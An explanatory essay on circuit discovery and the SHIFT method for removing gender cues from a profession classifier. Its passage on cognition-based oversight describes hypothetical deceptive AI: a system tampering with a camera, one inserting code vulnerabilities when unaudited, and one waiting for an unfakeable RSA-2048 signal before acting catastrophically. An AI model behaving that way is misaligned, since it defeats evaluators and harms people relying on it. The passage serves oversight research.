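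For each variant, they ran attribution patching with averaged slopes on 600 prompts and kept the top 5 per cent of connections. They then measured the circuit's faithfulness on 200 new prompts from its own variant and on the test prompts of related variants. This produces a grid of scores. Part of the grid for IOI in GPT-2 Small looks like this, with a row for each circuit and a column for each set of test prompts:

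| Found on | ABBA | BABA | Filler | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| BABA | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Filler | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.83 |

Each row shows how much a circuit's score drops on prompts other than those used to find it. The BABA circuit drops from 0.85 on BABA prompts to 0.55 on ABBA prompts. But the ABBA circuit scores only 0.59 on ABBA prompts, so it may be hard for any circuit of this size to do well on them. Comparing circuits within a column is fairer because the prompts are the same. On ABBA prompts, the BABA circuit scores only 0.04 lower than the ABBA circuit, but on BABA prompts, the ABBA circuit scores 0.33 lower than the BABA circuit.

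Rai and colleagues used the column comparison. They counted a transfer as a failure if the shortfall exceeded a noise floor, which they estimated by repeatedly resampling the test prompts. They compared 136 pairs of variants across GPT-2 Small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In 43 pairs each circuit worked on the other's prompts, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did.

They take only the seven mutual failures as strong evidence of distinct mechanisms. Three come from changing names to letters, which failed in both directions in every model. One is between the three-person and filler prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. The other three are entity-binding pairs in which one variant always asks about the last of eight boxes and the other about an earlier one. Addition and sequence completion had no mutual failures, so rewording a task does not always change the circuit that matters.

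The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret. One mechanism might include the other, or the two might partly overlap, but the search may also have done badly on one of the variants. In the grid above, the BABA circuit scores 0.89 on the filler prompts, while the circuit found on the filler prompts scores 0.56 on them. The algorithm therefore missed a much better circuit of the same size. When the filler circuit fails on BABA prompts, we can't conclude much about whether GPT-2 uses a different mechanism for them.

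The search explains only part of the difference between name orders. Rai and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment with a slower method that ablates each connection instead of estimating its effect. The ABBA circuit now scored 0.87 on its own prompts but still only 0.54 on BABA prompts. The BABA circuit scored 0.94 on BABA prompts and also worked on ABBA prompts. This fits Franco and colleagues' finding and suggests that the ABBA circuit omits something GPT-2 needs for BABA prompts.

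### Pooling prompts and sorting them

Running discovery on a wide mixture of prompts can fail to solve the problem, as Rai and colleagues show by mixing two plainly different tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness score of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as the dedicated circuits. But 55 per cent of its connections came only from the entity-binding circuit and 15 per cent only from the addition circuit, with 28 per cent shared. The algorithm had largely put two separate mechanisms into one circuit, and this could not be seen from the faithfulness scores.

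This did not happen in every mixture. With plain attribution patching, the mixed circuit for the same two tasks scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding. But it happened often enough that a high score on varied prompts is poor evidence of a single mechanism.

They propose sorting the prompts before looking for circuits. They compute the importance of every connection for each prompt, cluster the prompts on which similar connections matter, and run an ordinary discovery algorithm on each cluster. On the seven pairs with mutual failures, the clustering separated the two variants almost entirely. In four of the seven, the resulting circuits also divided clearly by which variant they worked on. Random groups of the same prompts produced such a division in two of the seven.

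For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also gave the algorithm the number of variants, which would be unknown for natural text. If the importance scores depend on a corrupted prompt that hides some cue, the clusters can't reflect that cue. Rai and colleagues present the clusters as hypotheses to test, which seems reasonable.

### Different connections, same computation

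A discovery method can also find different circuits for different prompts even when the model's computation stays the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, and must answer D. They kept the rule and layout fixed and changed only how common the words were in the model's training data. They ran ACDC 75 times, covering five Pythia models, five frequency conditions (four bands and a control that mixed them) and three samples of words for each condition.

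Circuits from different bands shared only slightly fewer connections than circuits from the same band. For the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, the average overlap in connections was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Two ACDC runs on rare words would have produced circuits that differed almost as much as the circuits from one run on rare words and one on common words. Someone who ran ACDC only once on each kind of word would have found two very different circuits, and could easily have concluded that the model copies rare words differently.

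The researchers then checked whether the differences affected performance. They took the core of connections that appeared in all five conditions, added those found in only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on every band. In Pythia-1.4B, the additional connections raised accuracy by 0.756 on the band where they were found and by 0.733 on the others, while the same number of random connections raised it by 0.010. The additional connections were therefore useful, but not specific to one kind of word. Across the five models, the gain on the other bands was between 81 and 97 per cent of the gain on the band where the connections were found.

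They also transplanted the model's internal state at the last word of one prompt into a run on another. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the transplanted state at least 94 per cent of the time. It made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. The likely explanation is that the model has several routes for the same information. ACDC removes connections one at a time, so once it has removed one route it has to keep another, and small differences between samples can decide which route it keeps.

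A test that finds no difference might just be insensitive, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two known mechanisms. The models had to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from a memorised table after another. In the six models where direct ablation confirmed that different components carried out the two rules, circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated runs on the same rule. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect a clear difference, although it might miss a subtler one in a larger model.

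The copying result also broadly held for subject-verb agreement. But all these circuits consist of attention heads, MLP layers and their connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues leave open whether circuits made of SAE features, like those SHIFT uses, vary in the same way.

### Scoring components or scoring connections

Whether a test reveals such differences depends on which connections it preserves. Edge-level scoring keeps only the connections that the algorithm selected and replaces the signals on all others. Source-level scoring keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection.

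Suppose a circuit contains 10 heads, each of which sends its output to 100 later components, and the algorithm selected one connection from each head. Edge-level scoring preserves 10 connections, while source-level scoring preserves 1,000. The source-level score therefore includes the effects of 990 connections that the algorithm did not select. A circuit with different connections from the same heads would get the same source-level score, so comparing the scores would not show which circuit has the right connections.

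Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the effect on the core shared by all five conditions. Across the five models, the core's accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 at edge level and from 0.51 to 0.99 at source level. The gap between the two ranged from 0.22 in the smallest model to 0.85 in the largest. But the core is a deliberately incomplete set of connections. In the four larger models, the complete circuits already retained at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy at edge level, so source-level scoring could not have inflated their scores by nearly as much.

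Source-level scoring is reasonable for testing whether certain components matter, but misleading as support for a claim that information flows along specific connections between them. Marks and colleagues measure faithfulness by ablating whole nodes, so a high score for a feature circuit is evidence about the choice of features but provides little evidence about the connections between them.

### Variation from resampling, rephrasing and the metric

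In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher try to separate the causes of disagreement between circuits. They distinguish between drawing new prompts from the same distribution, rewording the prompts, and moving from one individual prompt to another. They studied subject-verb agreement, IOI and year completion in GPT-2 and Pythia models.

To measure the effect of resampling, they took about 10,000 prompts per task, drew four subsets of 1,000, ran discovery on each and compared the circuits. They suspected that some of the variation came from how the standard algorithm, EAP-IG, averages slopes. The algorithm moves from the corrupted input to the clean one in $K$ equal steps and records the slope of the metric, $g_k$, and the activation, $a_k$, at each. Their alternative, CEAP, uses the same measurements but weights each slope by how far the activation moved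 during that step:

$$\text{EAP-IG: }\ \frac{a_K-a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: }\ \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k)$$

In an invented two-step example, one component's activation goes from 0 to 1 and then to 4. The metric rises by 5 per unit up to 1 and by 1 per unit after that, so the true effect is $5 + 3 = 8$. CEAP gives 8, but EAP-IG gives $2 \times (5+1) = 12$. A second component's activation rises steadily to 4, and the metric rises by 2.5 per unit throughout, so both methods give the true effect of 10. EAP-IG therefore ranks the two components in the wrong order. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks such components correctly when their effects are additive, which is only sometimes true in a real network.

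Across the experiments, circuits found with CEAP overlapped between subsets at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, and were about equally faithful. A better algorithm can therefore remove some of the variation caused by resampling, and that part of the variation is not evidence about the model.

Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 individual prompts and compared the circuits. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the circuit depended on how the prompt was worded. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between them. Noise in the algorithm can't easily explain this, because it should have reduced the overlap within the groups as well.

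The third source of variation is largely the way the score is calculated. Wu and colleagues define unfaithfulness as the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1. Faithfulness is the change in the circuit's output between the corrupted and clean prompts, divided by the change in the full model's output, so a tiny change in the full model can inflate the score. If the full model changes by 0.01 and the circuit by 0.11, the unfaithfulness is 10, although the two changes differ by only 0.10. If the full model changes by 0.9 and the circuit by 0.6, the unfaithfulness is only about 0.33, although the changes differ by 0.30. In their data, one prompt scored about 20 while most prompts from the same template scored close to 0. Such extreme scores usually came from prompts where the full model's output barely changed.

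The same problem affects comparisons between variants. Rai and colleagues excluded a pair of entity-binding variants in Qwen2.5-7B because the full and fully ablated models scored almost the same on one of them, which made the noise floor about 122 percentage points. Of the 817 scores in their grids, 125 are below 0 or above 1. This is another reason to trust the large, repeated failures in those grids more than any single score.

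### Spurious circuits and narrow ones

All three studies agree that running an algorithm once on one set of prompts does not identify *the* circuit for a task, but they disagree about what a change in the circuit means. Wu and colleagues infer from the low overlap between circuits found with different templates that models use redundant algorithms, and that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because someone can always write another template. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that structural differences are not enough evidence of different mechanisms.

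The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they varied different things. A rare word in the same position requires the same copying operation, whereas a new template can change where the relevant words are and how they relate. A model could plausibly handle the first change with one mechanism and the second with several. The near-zero overlap between template groups is also much more extreme than anything in the copying experiment. But measuring overlap can't rule out two interchangeable routes through the network, so the next step would be to test each group's circuits on the other group's prompts, as Rai and colleagues did with their variants.

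The claim that a comprehensive circuit is unattainable goes further than the evidence. Even with countless templates, there may be only a few mechanisms. The agreement templates fell into two groups, and Franco and colleagues also found distinct clusters. A researcher could describe each cluster and treat the descriptions together as the explanation of the task. But nobody can yet predict which cluster a new template will fall into, or whether it will need a new one.

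A prompt-specific circuit can be spurious or true of a narrow distribution. Researchers can tell which by repeating discovery on fresh samples and testing the results across conditions. In the copying task, the apparent specialisation for rare words was spurious, because the connections that seemed specific to one band helped in every band and rarely reappeared in another run. GPT-2's ABBA circuit looks like a true finding about a narrow distribution, not a general account of how GPT-2 identifies indirect objects. It works on ABBA prompts but fails on BABA prompts even when researchers ablate connections directly, and a method that doesn't use corrupted prompts also finds that name order matters.

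The profession experiment avoids some of these problems. Its biographies are ordinary text, so they don't all follow one template. Marks and colleagues set features to zero instead of using a corrupted prompt, so they can measure an active feature's effect even if the feature would have the same value in both versions of a sentence. But resampling the training biographies, however many times, would not separate gender from profession.

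## How SHIFT finds and removes spurious features

The training biographies can't separate gender from profession, so SHIFT relies on a person to do it. That person looks at the features a classifier uses and decides which of them have anything to do with being a nurse or a professor. The discovery algorithm makes this possible by cutting a huge number of features down to a list that someone can read in an afternoon. Marks and colleagues expand the acronym as "Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming" in their introduction and as "Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming" where they describe the method.

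### From half a million features to 67

Marks and colleagues trained one SAE for Pythia-70M's word embeddings, the vectors that represent each word as it enters the network. They trained three more for each layer, one each for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Each SAE has 32,768 features, 64 times the 512 numbers in one of Pythia-70M's activation vectors. The profession classifier reads the residual stream after the fifth of six layers, and the SAEs up to that point have about half a million features in total. Few of these are active on any one word. On average, a word activates 3 features in the embedding SAE and 215 in the busiest attention SAE.

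To measure what each feature does, the researchers replace the activation vector, wherever they have an SAE, with the sum of its features, the constant and the error term. This sum equals the original vector, so the network's outputs stay the same, but the researchers can now set each feature activation $f_i$ to zero separately.

This works only because of the error term $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$. Without it, the network would run on the SAE's approximation and perform noticeably worse. Using the approximation after the fifth layer raises Pythia-70M's prediction loss by 0.48, which is like dividing the probability of each correct next word by about 1.6. A circuit found in the degraded network might not describe the original. The error is also a node in the graph, so the algorithm can measure how much of a behaviour the SAE failed to capture.

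However, nobody can judge whether an error term is about gender. The error is the part of the activation that the features don't capture on a given input, so unlike a feature, it has no fixed direction or set of texts on which it is typically active. SHIFT ablates only features, so any gender information in the error terms stays in the classifier.

The error term also causes a problem when computing gradients. It equals $\mathbf{x}$ minus the SAE's reconstruction, so if it is recomputed when a feature's activation changes, it cancels the change in the reconstruction. Their sum stays the same, and every feature appears to have no effect. Marks and colleagues avoid this by holding the error constant. The slope of the metric with respect to a feature's activation is then $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} m \cdot \mathbf{v}_i$, the rate at which the metric changes as $\mathbf{x}$ moves in that feature's direction.

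Because Marks and colleagues use zeros as replacement values for biographies, the indirect effect of a feature is the effect of switching it off:

$$\mathrm{IE}(m; f_i; x) = m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(f_i = 0)) - m(x)$$

The metric $m$ is $-\log C(y \mid x)$, where $C(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. This is the classifier's loss, so a positive effect means that the classifier does worse without the feature. A feature that is inactive on a biography has zero effect there. A circuit found on the biased training set can therefore contain only features that are active on male professors or female nurses, which excludes any feature that is active only on male nurses.

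The researchers estimate this effect from the slopes at ten activation levels between zero and the feature's actual value:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\mathrm{ig}} = (0 - f_i) \times \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\right|_{\frac{k}{10} f_i}$$

This method, integrated gradients, helps most when a feature's activation is well above the level needed to make the classifier certain. Suppose a feature for "she" has an activation of 4, and the loss falls by 5 as the activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. Switching the feature off would therefore raise the loss by 5. The one-step estimate uses only the slope at 4, which is 0, so it misses the feature. The ten-step estimate uses the slopes at 0, 0.4, 0.8 and so on up to 3.6. The first three are $-5$ and the rest are 0, so the average is $-1.5$ and the estimate is $-4 \times -1.5 = 6$. This is slightly higher than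 the true effect of 5, but it keeps the feature on the list.

Marks and colleagues checked the ten-step estimate's advantage in the early layers on 30 sentences from a grammar task, so we have to assume it also holds for biographies. The extra computation grows with the network's depth, because changing an early feature changes the later ones and the algorithm has to repeat the ten steps for successive stages.

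A feature can also be active at many positions in a text. In a grammar template, the fifth word always has the same role, so the researchers can treat a feature at the fifth word as its own node. Word positions in biographies have no fixed role, so the researchers add up a feature's effects over all positions in each biography and then average the totals across biographies. Each feature therefore appears in the circuit only once.

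This scoring favours cues that occur often. Suppose each "she" has an effect of 0.05 and the average biography contains three, so the feature for "she" scores 0.15. A feature for "RN" (registered nurse) might have an effect of 0.3 per occurrence but occur only once in every four biographies, so it would score 0.075. Marks and colleagues kept features with an absolute score above 0.1, which would include "she" and exclude "RN".

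With that threshold, the profession circuit had 67 features. Marks (2024), in *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*, a post about the purpose of SHIFT, calls the cut-off arbitrary. A lower threshold gives the person more to read, while a higher one leaves more features unexamined. Features below the threshold stay on, and many weak gender features could together have a substantial effect.

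The algorithm also scores the connections between nodes. For an upstream node $u$ and a downstream node $d$, it multiplies the change in $u$ by the slope of $d$ with respect to $u$ and by the slope of the metric with respect to $d$. If switching off a "she" feature lowers a later "woman" feature by 2, and each unit of that drop raises the loss by 0.1, the connection scores 0.2. For connections between one layer's residual stream and the next, the algorithm subtracts the effect that passes through the attention and MLP components in between, to avoid counting it twice.

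The threshold for connections in the profession circuit was 0.01, but Marks notes that the connections played no role in the SHIFT experiment. A person could do everything SHIFT requires with a ranked list of features. This limits what we can learn about circuit discovery from the experiment, because its result would have been the same if every connection in the circuit had been wrong.

### What the person sees and decides

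The full procedure has four steps:

1. Run the discovery algorithm on the classifier and its own training data to find the features behind its accuracy.
2. Have a person inspect each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero on every input.
4. Optionally, train the resulting classifier further on the same data.

The last step retrains the probe to repair damage from the ablation. The original probe set its weights on activations that included the gender features, so it may do badly at recognising professions without them. In the experiment, Marks and colleagues retrained only the probe and left the language model unchanged. Gender still predicts profession in the training data, so the probe can relearn the cue unless the ablation has removed all the usable gender information. Retraining is therefore a harder test of the ablation than step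 3 alone. It raised accuracy in the profession experiment from 88.5 to 93.1 per cent.

In step 2, the person sees three kinds of evidence about a feature: the words on which it is most active, the words whose probability changes most when someone ablates the feature from the language model, and passages shaded to show where and how strongly the feature is active. The passages come from The Pile, a large collection of web pages, books, papers and other text for training language models, rather than from the biographies.

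One feature in the profession circuit is active on female-related words in biographies of women and promotes words like "husband" and "née". Marks and colleagues judged it irrelevant and switched it off. They kept another that is active on "nurse", "RN" and related words. Sometimes the list of words a feature promotes is more helpful than the passages where it is active. One feature, for example, has no clear pattern of activity but promotes "himself", "beard" and "bald". In total, Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant.

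Marks and colleagues asked outside raters to score the interpretability of the 30 most important features in the profession circuit from 0 to 100. The features averaged 81.5, compared with 36.0 for neurons chosen in the same way. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might have found the task harder. They also often labeled features by topic and overlooked grammar. For instance, a rater might describe a feature as "text about politics" when it responds to plural nouns.

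This probably does little harm when the question is whether a feature concerns gender. It would matter more if the spurious cue were grammatical, such as nurses being described in the present tense and professors in the past.

The person doesn't need any labels but does need to know the task. That knowledge replaces the missing data because it lets the person reject a feature for "she" even though nothing in the training set shows that the feature is spurious. The decision is harder when a feature relates to both the intended signal and the cue. For example, a feature for childbirth might be active on descriptions of midwifery and on mentions of someone's children. SHIFT has no rule for such cases, and the person can only keep the feature or switch it off.

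Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a method that works even if nobody knows the unintended signal in advance, and no step of the procedure requires anyone to name it. But the researchers built the dataset around gender and then judged the features themselves, so their experiment doesn't test whether someone unaware of the signal would find it. Such a person would very likely succeed here, because 55 of the 67 features pointed to gender. It's much less clear that they would succeed if the signal accounted for only three of the 67 features, or if it were something people don't think of as a category.

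### Why do without disambiguating labels

Older methods for stopping a classifier from relying on a spurious cue include giving more weight to examples that break the pattern, training directly for worst-group accuracy, and erasing a concept from the model's activations. Marks and colleagues point out that all of these methods need disambiguating labels.

To erase gender, a researcher would usually find the direction in the activations that best separates men from women and remove it. In the biased training set, all the men are professors and all the women are nurses, so the same direction also best separates professors from nurses. Removing it would remove much of the profession signal too. Reweighting doesn't help either, because the training set has no male nurses to give more weight to.

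Adding biographies of male nurses to the training data would be easy, but the experiment deliberately leaves them out to imitate cases where better data is hard to get. Marks describes one such case in his 2025 essay *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*. If every chest X-ray showing pneumonia came from one hospital and every healthy one from another, a classifier could learn to recognise the hospital, and fixing the data might require moving sick patients between hospitals. Even so, Marks advises people outside research to try to get better data before they turn to interpretability. He also thinks standard training methods will usually beat interpretability on any problem that people can easily observe in a model's behaviour. On this view, SHIFT is for problems where nobody can get the data that would reveal or correct the fault.

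### Classifiers that behave identically

Marks's 2024 post turns this into a general problem. Take two classifiers, $C_1$ and $C_2$, that give the same answer on every input in some set $D_a$:

$$C_1(x) = C_2(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in D_a$$

One classifier does the intended task and the other does something else, so the second is less accurate on the full range of inputs $D$. An overseer must work out which is which. The overseer can run both on $D_a$ and inspect their activations, but has no labelled example on which they disagree. In a relaxed version of the problem, the overseer also has unlabelled inputs from outside $D_a$, which are unavailable in the hard version.

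Let $D_a$ be the set of male professors and female nurses. A perfect profession classifier and a perfect gender classifier give the same output on every example in this set, so the overseer can tell them apart only by examining the networks' internals.

To apply SHIFT to this problem, one would find the important features of both classifiers, look for ones that seem suspicious given the task, and choose the classifier with fewer of them. The actual experiment had one biased classifier and no good one to compare it with, which Marks thinks made the task harder, if anything. Counting suspicious features seems a crude way to choose, since one SAE might represent gender with 5 features and another with 50. It would still work if the good classifier had almost no suspicious features.

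Marks cares about this problem because he sees the same structure in the oversight of advanced AI systems. Developers train these systems to produce outputs that human evaluators rate highly, which a system can do either by doing what the evaluators want or by doing what only looks good to them. In one of his examples, an AI system guards a diamond, and evaluators check on the diamond by camera. A system that protects the diamond and one that tampers with the camera after a theft can both produce an image of the diamond in place. In another example, a system writes secure code when it expects an audit and inserts vulnerabilities when it doesn't.

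Marks argues that if evaluators can't distinguish good systems from bad ones by their outputs, they need to look at how the systems arrive at those outputs. He calls this cognition-based oversight. Real systems rarely produce identical outputs, so in practice "identical" means that evaluators can't judge the differences. Classifiers are a useful simplification because their outputs can be exactly the same on every available input.

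The 2025 essay gives a more extreme case, in which a model behaves well until it is sure that it can do something catastrophic and get away with it. Testers could try to stage such an opportunity, but the model might wait for evidence that they can't fake. The traditional example of such evidence is the factors of RSA-2048, a number too large to factor with known methods and present computers. The model would then behave well on every test that the developers can run.

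Marks acknowledges that SHIFT doesn't solve these harder cases. Suppose one classifier labels statements by whether they are true, and another by whether a smart human would believe them. The two agree on statements that people can check. Marks expects that SHIFT would find the important features of both classifiers, but that an overseer couldn't tell a feature for "true" from a feature for "true according to smart humans". Both features are active on the same checkable statements, so the problem of distinguishing the classifiers becomes the problem of distinguishing their features. A commenter on the post suggested that the second classifier might be recognizable by a feature for how smart the person asking is. That's possible, but an overseer couldn't count on it.

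Marks is more hopeful about the diamond, because a classifier that reports what the camera shows has to represent the camera on every input, which a classifier that reports whether the diamond is there needn't do to the same extent. A feature for cameras would be as easy to recognise as a feature for "she". He says the interpretation step was trivial in the profession experiment, so the experiment is best seen as an easy case of the problem, in which the wrong classifier uses concepts plainly irrelevant to the task.

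He also sees a weakness in how researchers interpret features, because they look only at the texts that activate a feature and the words it promotes. These are its inputs and outputs, even though the goal was to look beyond inputs and outputs. He would like to understand features by how they interact with other features in a circuit, which would require the connections that SHIFT left unused.

### Whether web text supplies the missing data

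In the comments, a reader questioned whether the experiment belonged to the hard version of the problem. Marks and colleagues trained their SAEs on The Pile and used passages from it to interpret the features. The Pile surely contains many texts about male nurses and female professors, on which the two classifiers would disagree. People label a feature only by noticing what the passages that activate it have in common, so the reader suspected that the interpretation worked mostly because of these texts. If so, the experiment is closer to the relaxed version, where the overseer has unlabelled examples that break the pattern.

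Marks replied that he strongly expected the features to be about as easy to interpret from the biased biographies alone. Some are active only on female pronouns, which a person would notice. Strictly speaking, the biographies couldn't rule out that a feature is active on female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but he considered that hypothesis crazy. He accepted that such hypotheses might be harder to dismiss with larger models and subtler behaviours.

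The paper's main claim is about labels, so the objection doesn't affect it. Marks and colleagues disclose that the interpretation step uses additional unlabelled text, but they used no additional labels or other biographies. Marks's definition of the hard version also explicitly allows text from the model's pretraining data. The reader's point is that allowing this text may reveal most of the information the hard version was meant to withhold.

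Marks's reply is convincing for features that respond to particular words. Gender and profession are perfectly correlated across the training biographies, but different words within a biography indicate each one. In "She is a registered nurse at a hospital in Ohio", a feature for female pronouns is active on "She" and a feature for nursing is active on "registered nurse". One biography is nearly enough to tell the two features apart, even without an example of a male nurse.

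The reply is weaker for features that depend on wider context. Suppose a feature stays active for the rest of a biography once the model has identified the subject as a woman. On the biased set, it would be active in every nurse's biography and no professor's, so it would look exactly like a feature for nurses. The feature that promotes "husband" and "née" is a milder case. Marks and colleagues describe it as active on female-related words in biographies of women, but on the biased set, "in biographies of nurses" would be equally accurate. That description is quite close to the hypothesis that Marks called crazy. A person would probably switch the feature off under either description, because of the words it promotes.

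The objection also applies to the training of the SAEs, which Marks's reply does not address. SAEs learn separate features for things that vary separately in their training text. Suppose an activation vector contains a direction for "woman" and a perpendicular direction for "nurse", each with strength 1, and that the two always occur together in the training text. An SAE could represent them with two features, each with an activation of 1, or with one feature halfway between them, with an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Both options reconstruct the vector perfectly. But SAE training penalises the sum of the activations, which is 2 in the first case and 1.41 in the second, so it favours the merged feature, and a person could then not remove gender without also removing nursing.

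An SAE trained only on the biased biographies might therefore fail to separate the broader concepts of gender and profession, even if it had separate features for "she" and "nurse". Marks and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on about 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from The Pile, which often mentions women and nurses separately. Pythia-70M was trained on the same collection. Some of the information that separates gender from profession very probably came from this training data, before anyone looked at a feature.

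How much this matters depends on the application. Most people who want to correct a classifier built on a language model can get plenty of general text, and using that text to make the correction without labelling any of it is an achievement. But it helps only when the concepts sometimes occur separately in the text. General text mentions many women who aren't nurses, but it may include few examples where what an AI system knows differs from what its evaluators would believe, at least on questions that no human can check.

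Researchers could easily test Marks's claim about interpretation by showing people the same 67 features with passages from the biased biographies instead of The Pile. Testing the role of SAE training would take more work, because it would require training new SAEs on text without male nurses or female professors. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* reports that embedding features account for much of the de-biasing. This favours Marks on the first test, because people could recognise single-word features from almost any text. It also makes the profession experiment a weak test of the part of his argument most open to doubt, which concerns features that a model builds from many words.

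## The Bias in Bios experiment and its results

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on a dataset that other researchers had built to study gender bias in recruitment software. It matters for the test that those researchers took each person's gender from the pronouns in the text and had already tried deleting the gendered words.

### Where the biographies came from

For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues searched sixteen snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". They kept the 28 most frequent occupations and removed duplicates, which left 397,340 biographies with a median length of 72 tokens. The job title in the first sentence is the label, and the rest of the biography is the text to classify. Professors are the largest group, with 118,400 biographies,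 or about 30 per cent. Nurses make up 4.78 per cent of the copy that LabHC publishes on Hugging Face.

Cutting the first sentence doesn't always hide the profession. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* includes two sample biographies. One later lists jobs as "Staff Nurse" and "Nurse Manager", and the other mentions an assistant professor post. Many biographies probably contain words that reveal the profession as plainly as "she" reveals the gender.

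De-Arteaga and colleagues treated pronouns as a sign of how each person identifies, because web biographies are usually in the third person and usually written by their subjects or people who know them. They acknowledge that using only two gender categories leaves some people out. For a test of SHIFT, it matters more that the gender label records only which pronouns a biography uses. Without the pronouns, a classifier can recover the label only from words correlated with it.

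### What its makers found when they removed gendered words

De-Arteaga and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier to predict all 28 occupations. One used only the presence or absence of each word, one used an average of word embeddings, and one was a recurrent neural network, which reads the words in order. They trained each kind on the original text, and again on the text with the person's first name and eleven words deleted: "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms".

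The Bias in Bios experiment measured bias in each occupation as the gap between the share of women and the share of men whom the classifier labelled correctly. With the original text, the word-presence classifier recognised 71 per cent of male surgeons but only 54.5 per cent of female surgeons. Each gender did worse in occupations where it was scarce. The correlation between the gap and an occupation's share of women was between 0.82 and 0.86 for the three classifiers.

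Deleting the words reduced the gaps and left overall accuracy about the same, but some gaps remained large and the correlations fell only to between 0.71 and 0.74. To measure the remaining gender information, the researchers trained new classifiers to predict gender from the edited biographies, using equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations so that occupation did not predict gender. The word-presence classifier was right 65.5 per cent of the time and the recurrent network 68.2 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The network relied most on "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that deleting explicit indicators is not enough to remove gender bias from an occupation classifier.

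They also swapped the explicit gender words for those of the other gender instead of removing them. This changed between 4.6 and 12.2 per cent of predictions, depending on the classifier. So in the full dataset, these words influence a minority of decisions.

### The ambiguous set and the balanced set

Marks and colleagues deliberately made the problem much worse by drawing an ambiguous training set from the full dataset, containing only male professors, labelled 0, and female nurses, labelled 1. They also drew a balanced set, with equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses, to measure how well a classifier had learned the profession.

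The classifier is a linear probe on the activations of Pythia-70M. For each biography, the researchers averaged the residual stream over all tokens and trained the probe on the result by logistic regression. If $\mathbf{h}_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$, the probe's score for a biography of $T$ tokens is

$$s = \mathbf{w}\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{h}_t\Big) + c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_t + c$$

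where $\mathbf{w}$ and $c$ are what the probe learns. A positive score means "nurse". The second form shows that every token casts its own vote and the probe averages the votes. Suppose that $c$ is 0 and a male nurse's biography has 60 tokens. Each of three uses of "he" votes $-20$, one use of "nurse" votes $+30$, and the rest vote 0. The score is $(-60+30)/60 = -0.5$, so the probe labels him a professor. A later token's activations can also carry information from earlier in the text, but a cue that one word gives away can affect the score without the model having to carry it anywhere.

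The probe reads the penultimate layer because that layer gave the best accuracy on held-out biographies from the ambiguous set. This choice required no examples that break the pattern.

Many of the 55 features that Marks and colleagues removed from the 67-feature circuit detect gendered pronouns or names. The 12 they kept include the feature for nursing words and another that is active on passages about science and academia.

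The ICLR 2025 version of the paper adds Gemma-2-2B, a model with roughly 30 times as many parameters. Marks and colleagues used SAEs that other researchers had published for it, each with 16,384 features. They left out the SAEs for the word embeddings because these were experimental, so the circuit had no embedding features. They also excluded features that are active mainly on the marker at the start of every text, because nobody could interpret them. The circuit had 46 features, and they switched off all but three.

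On Gemma, many layers did equally well on the ambiguous set. Marks and colleagues used the balanced set to pick layer 22, where the original classifier generalised worst, to leave the most room for improvement. They disclose this as the only choice they made with the balanced set. The choice doesn't help a person decide which features to remove, but it makes the improvement from SHIFT look larger, because the original classifier is worse than one from a typical layer would be.

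### The results

The table gives percentage accuracies on the balanced set, with Pythia-70M first and Gemma-2-2B second in each cell. The gender figure is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as "man" and "nurse" as "woman". The ideal gender figure is 50, because a perfect profession classifier would match only on male professors and female nurses, who make up half the set.

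| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 / 67.7 | 87.4 / 81.9 | 24.4 / 18.2 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 / 67.3 | 87.5 / 82.3 | 24.4 / 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 / 90.2 | 60.1 / 50.1 | 67.7 / 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 / 76.0 | 54.0 / 51.5 | 76.0 / 50.0 |
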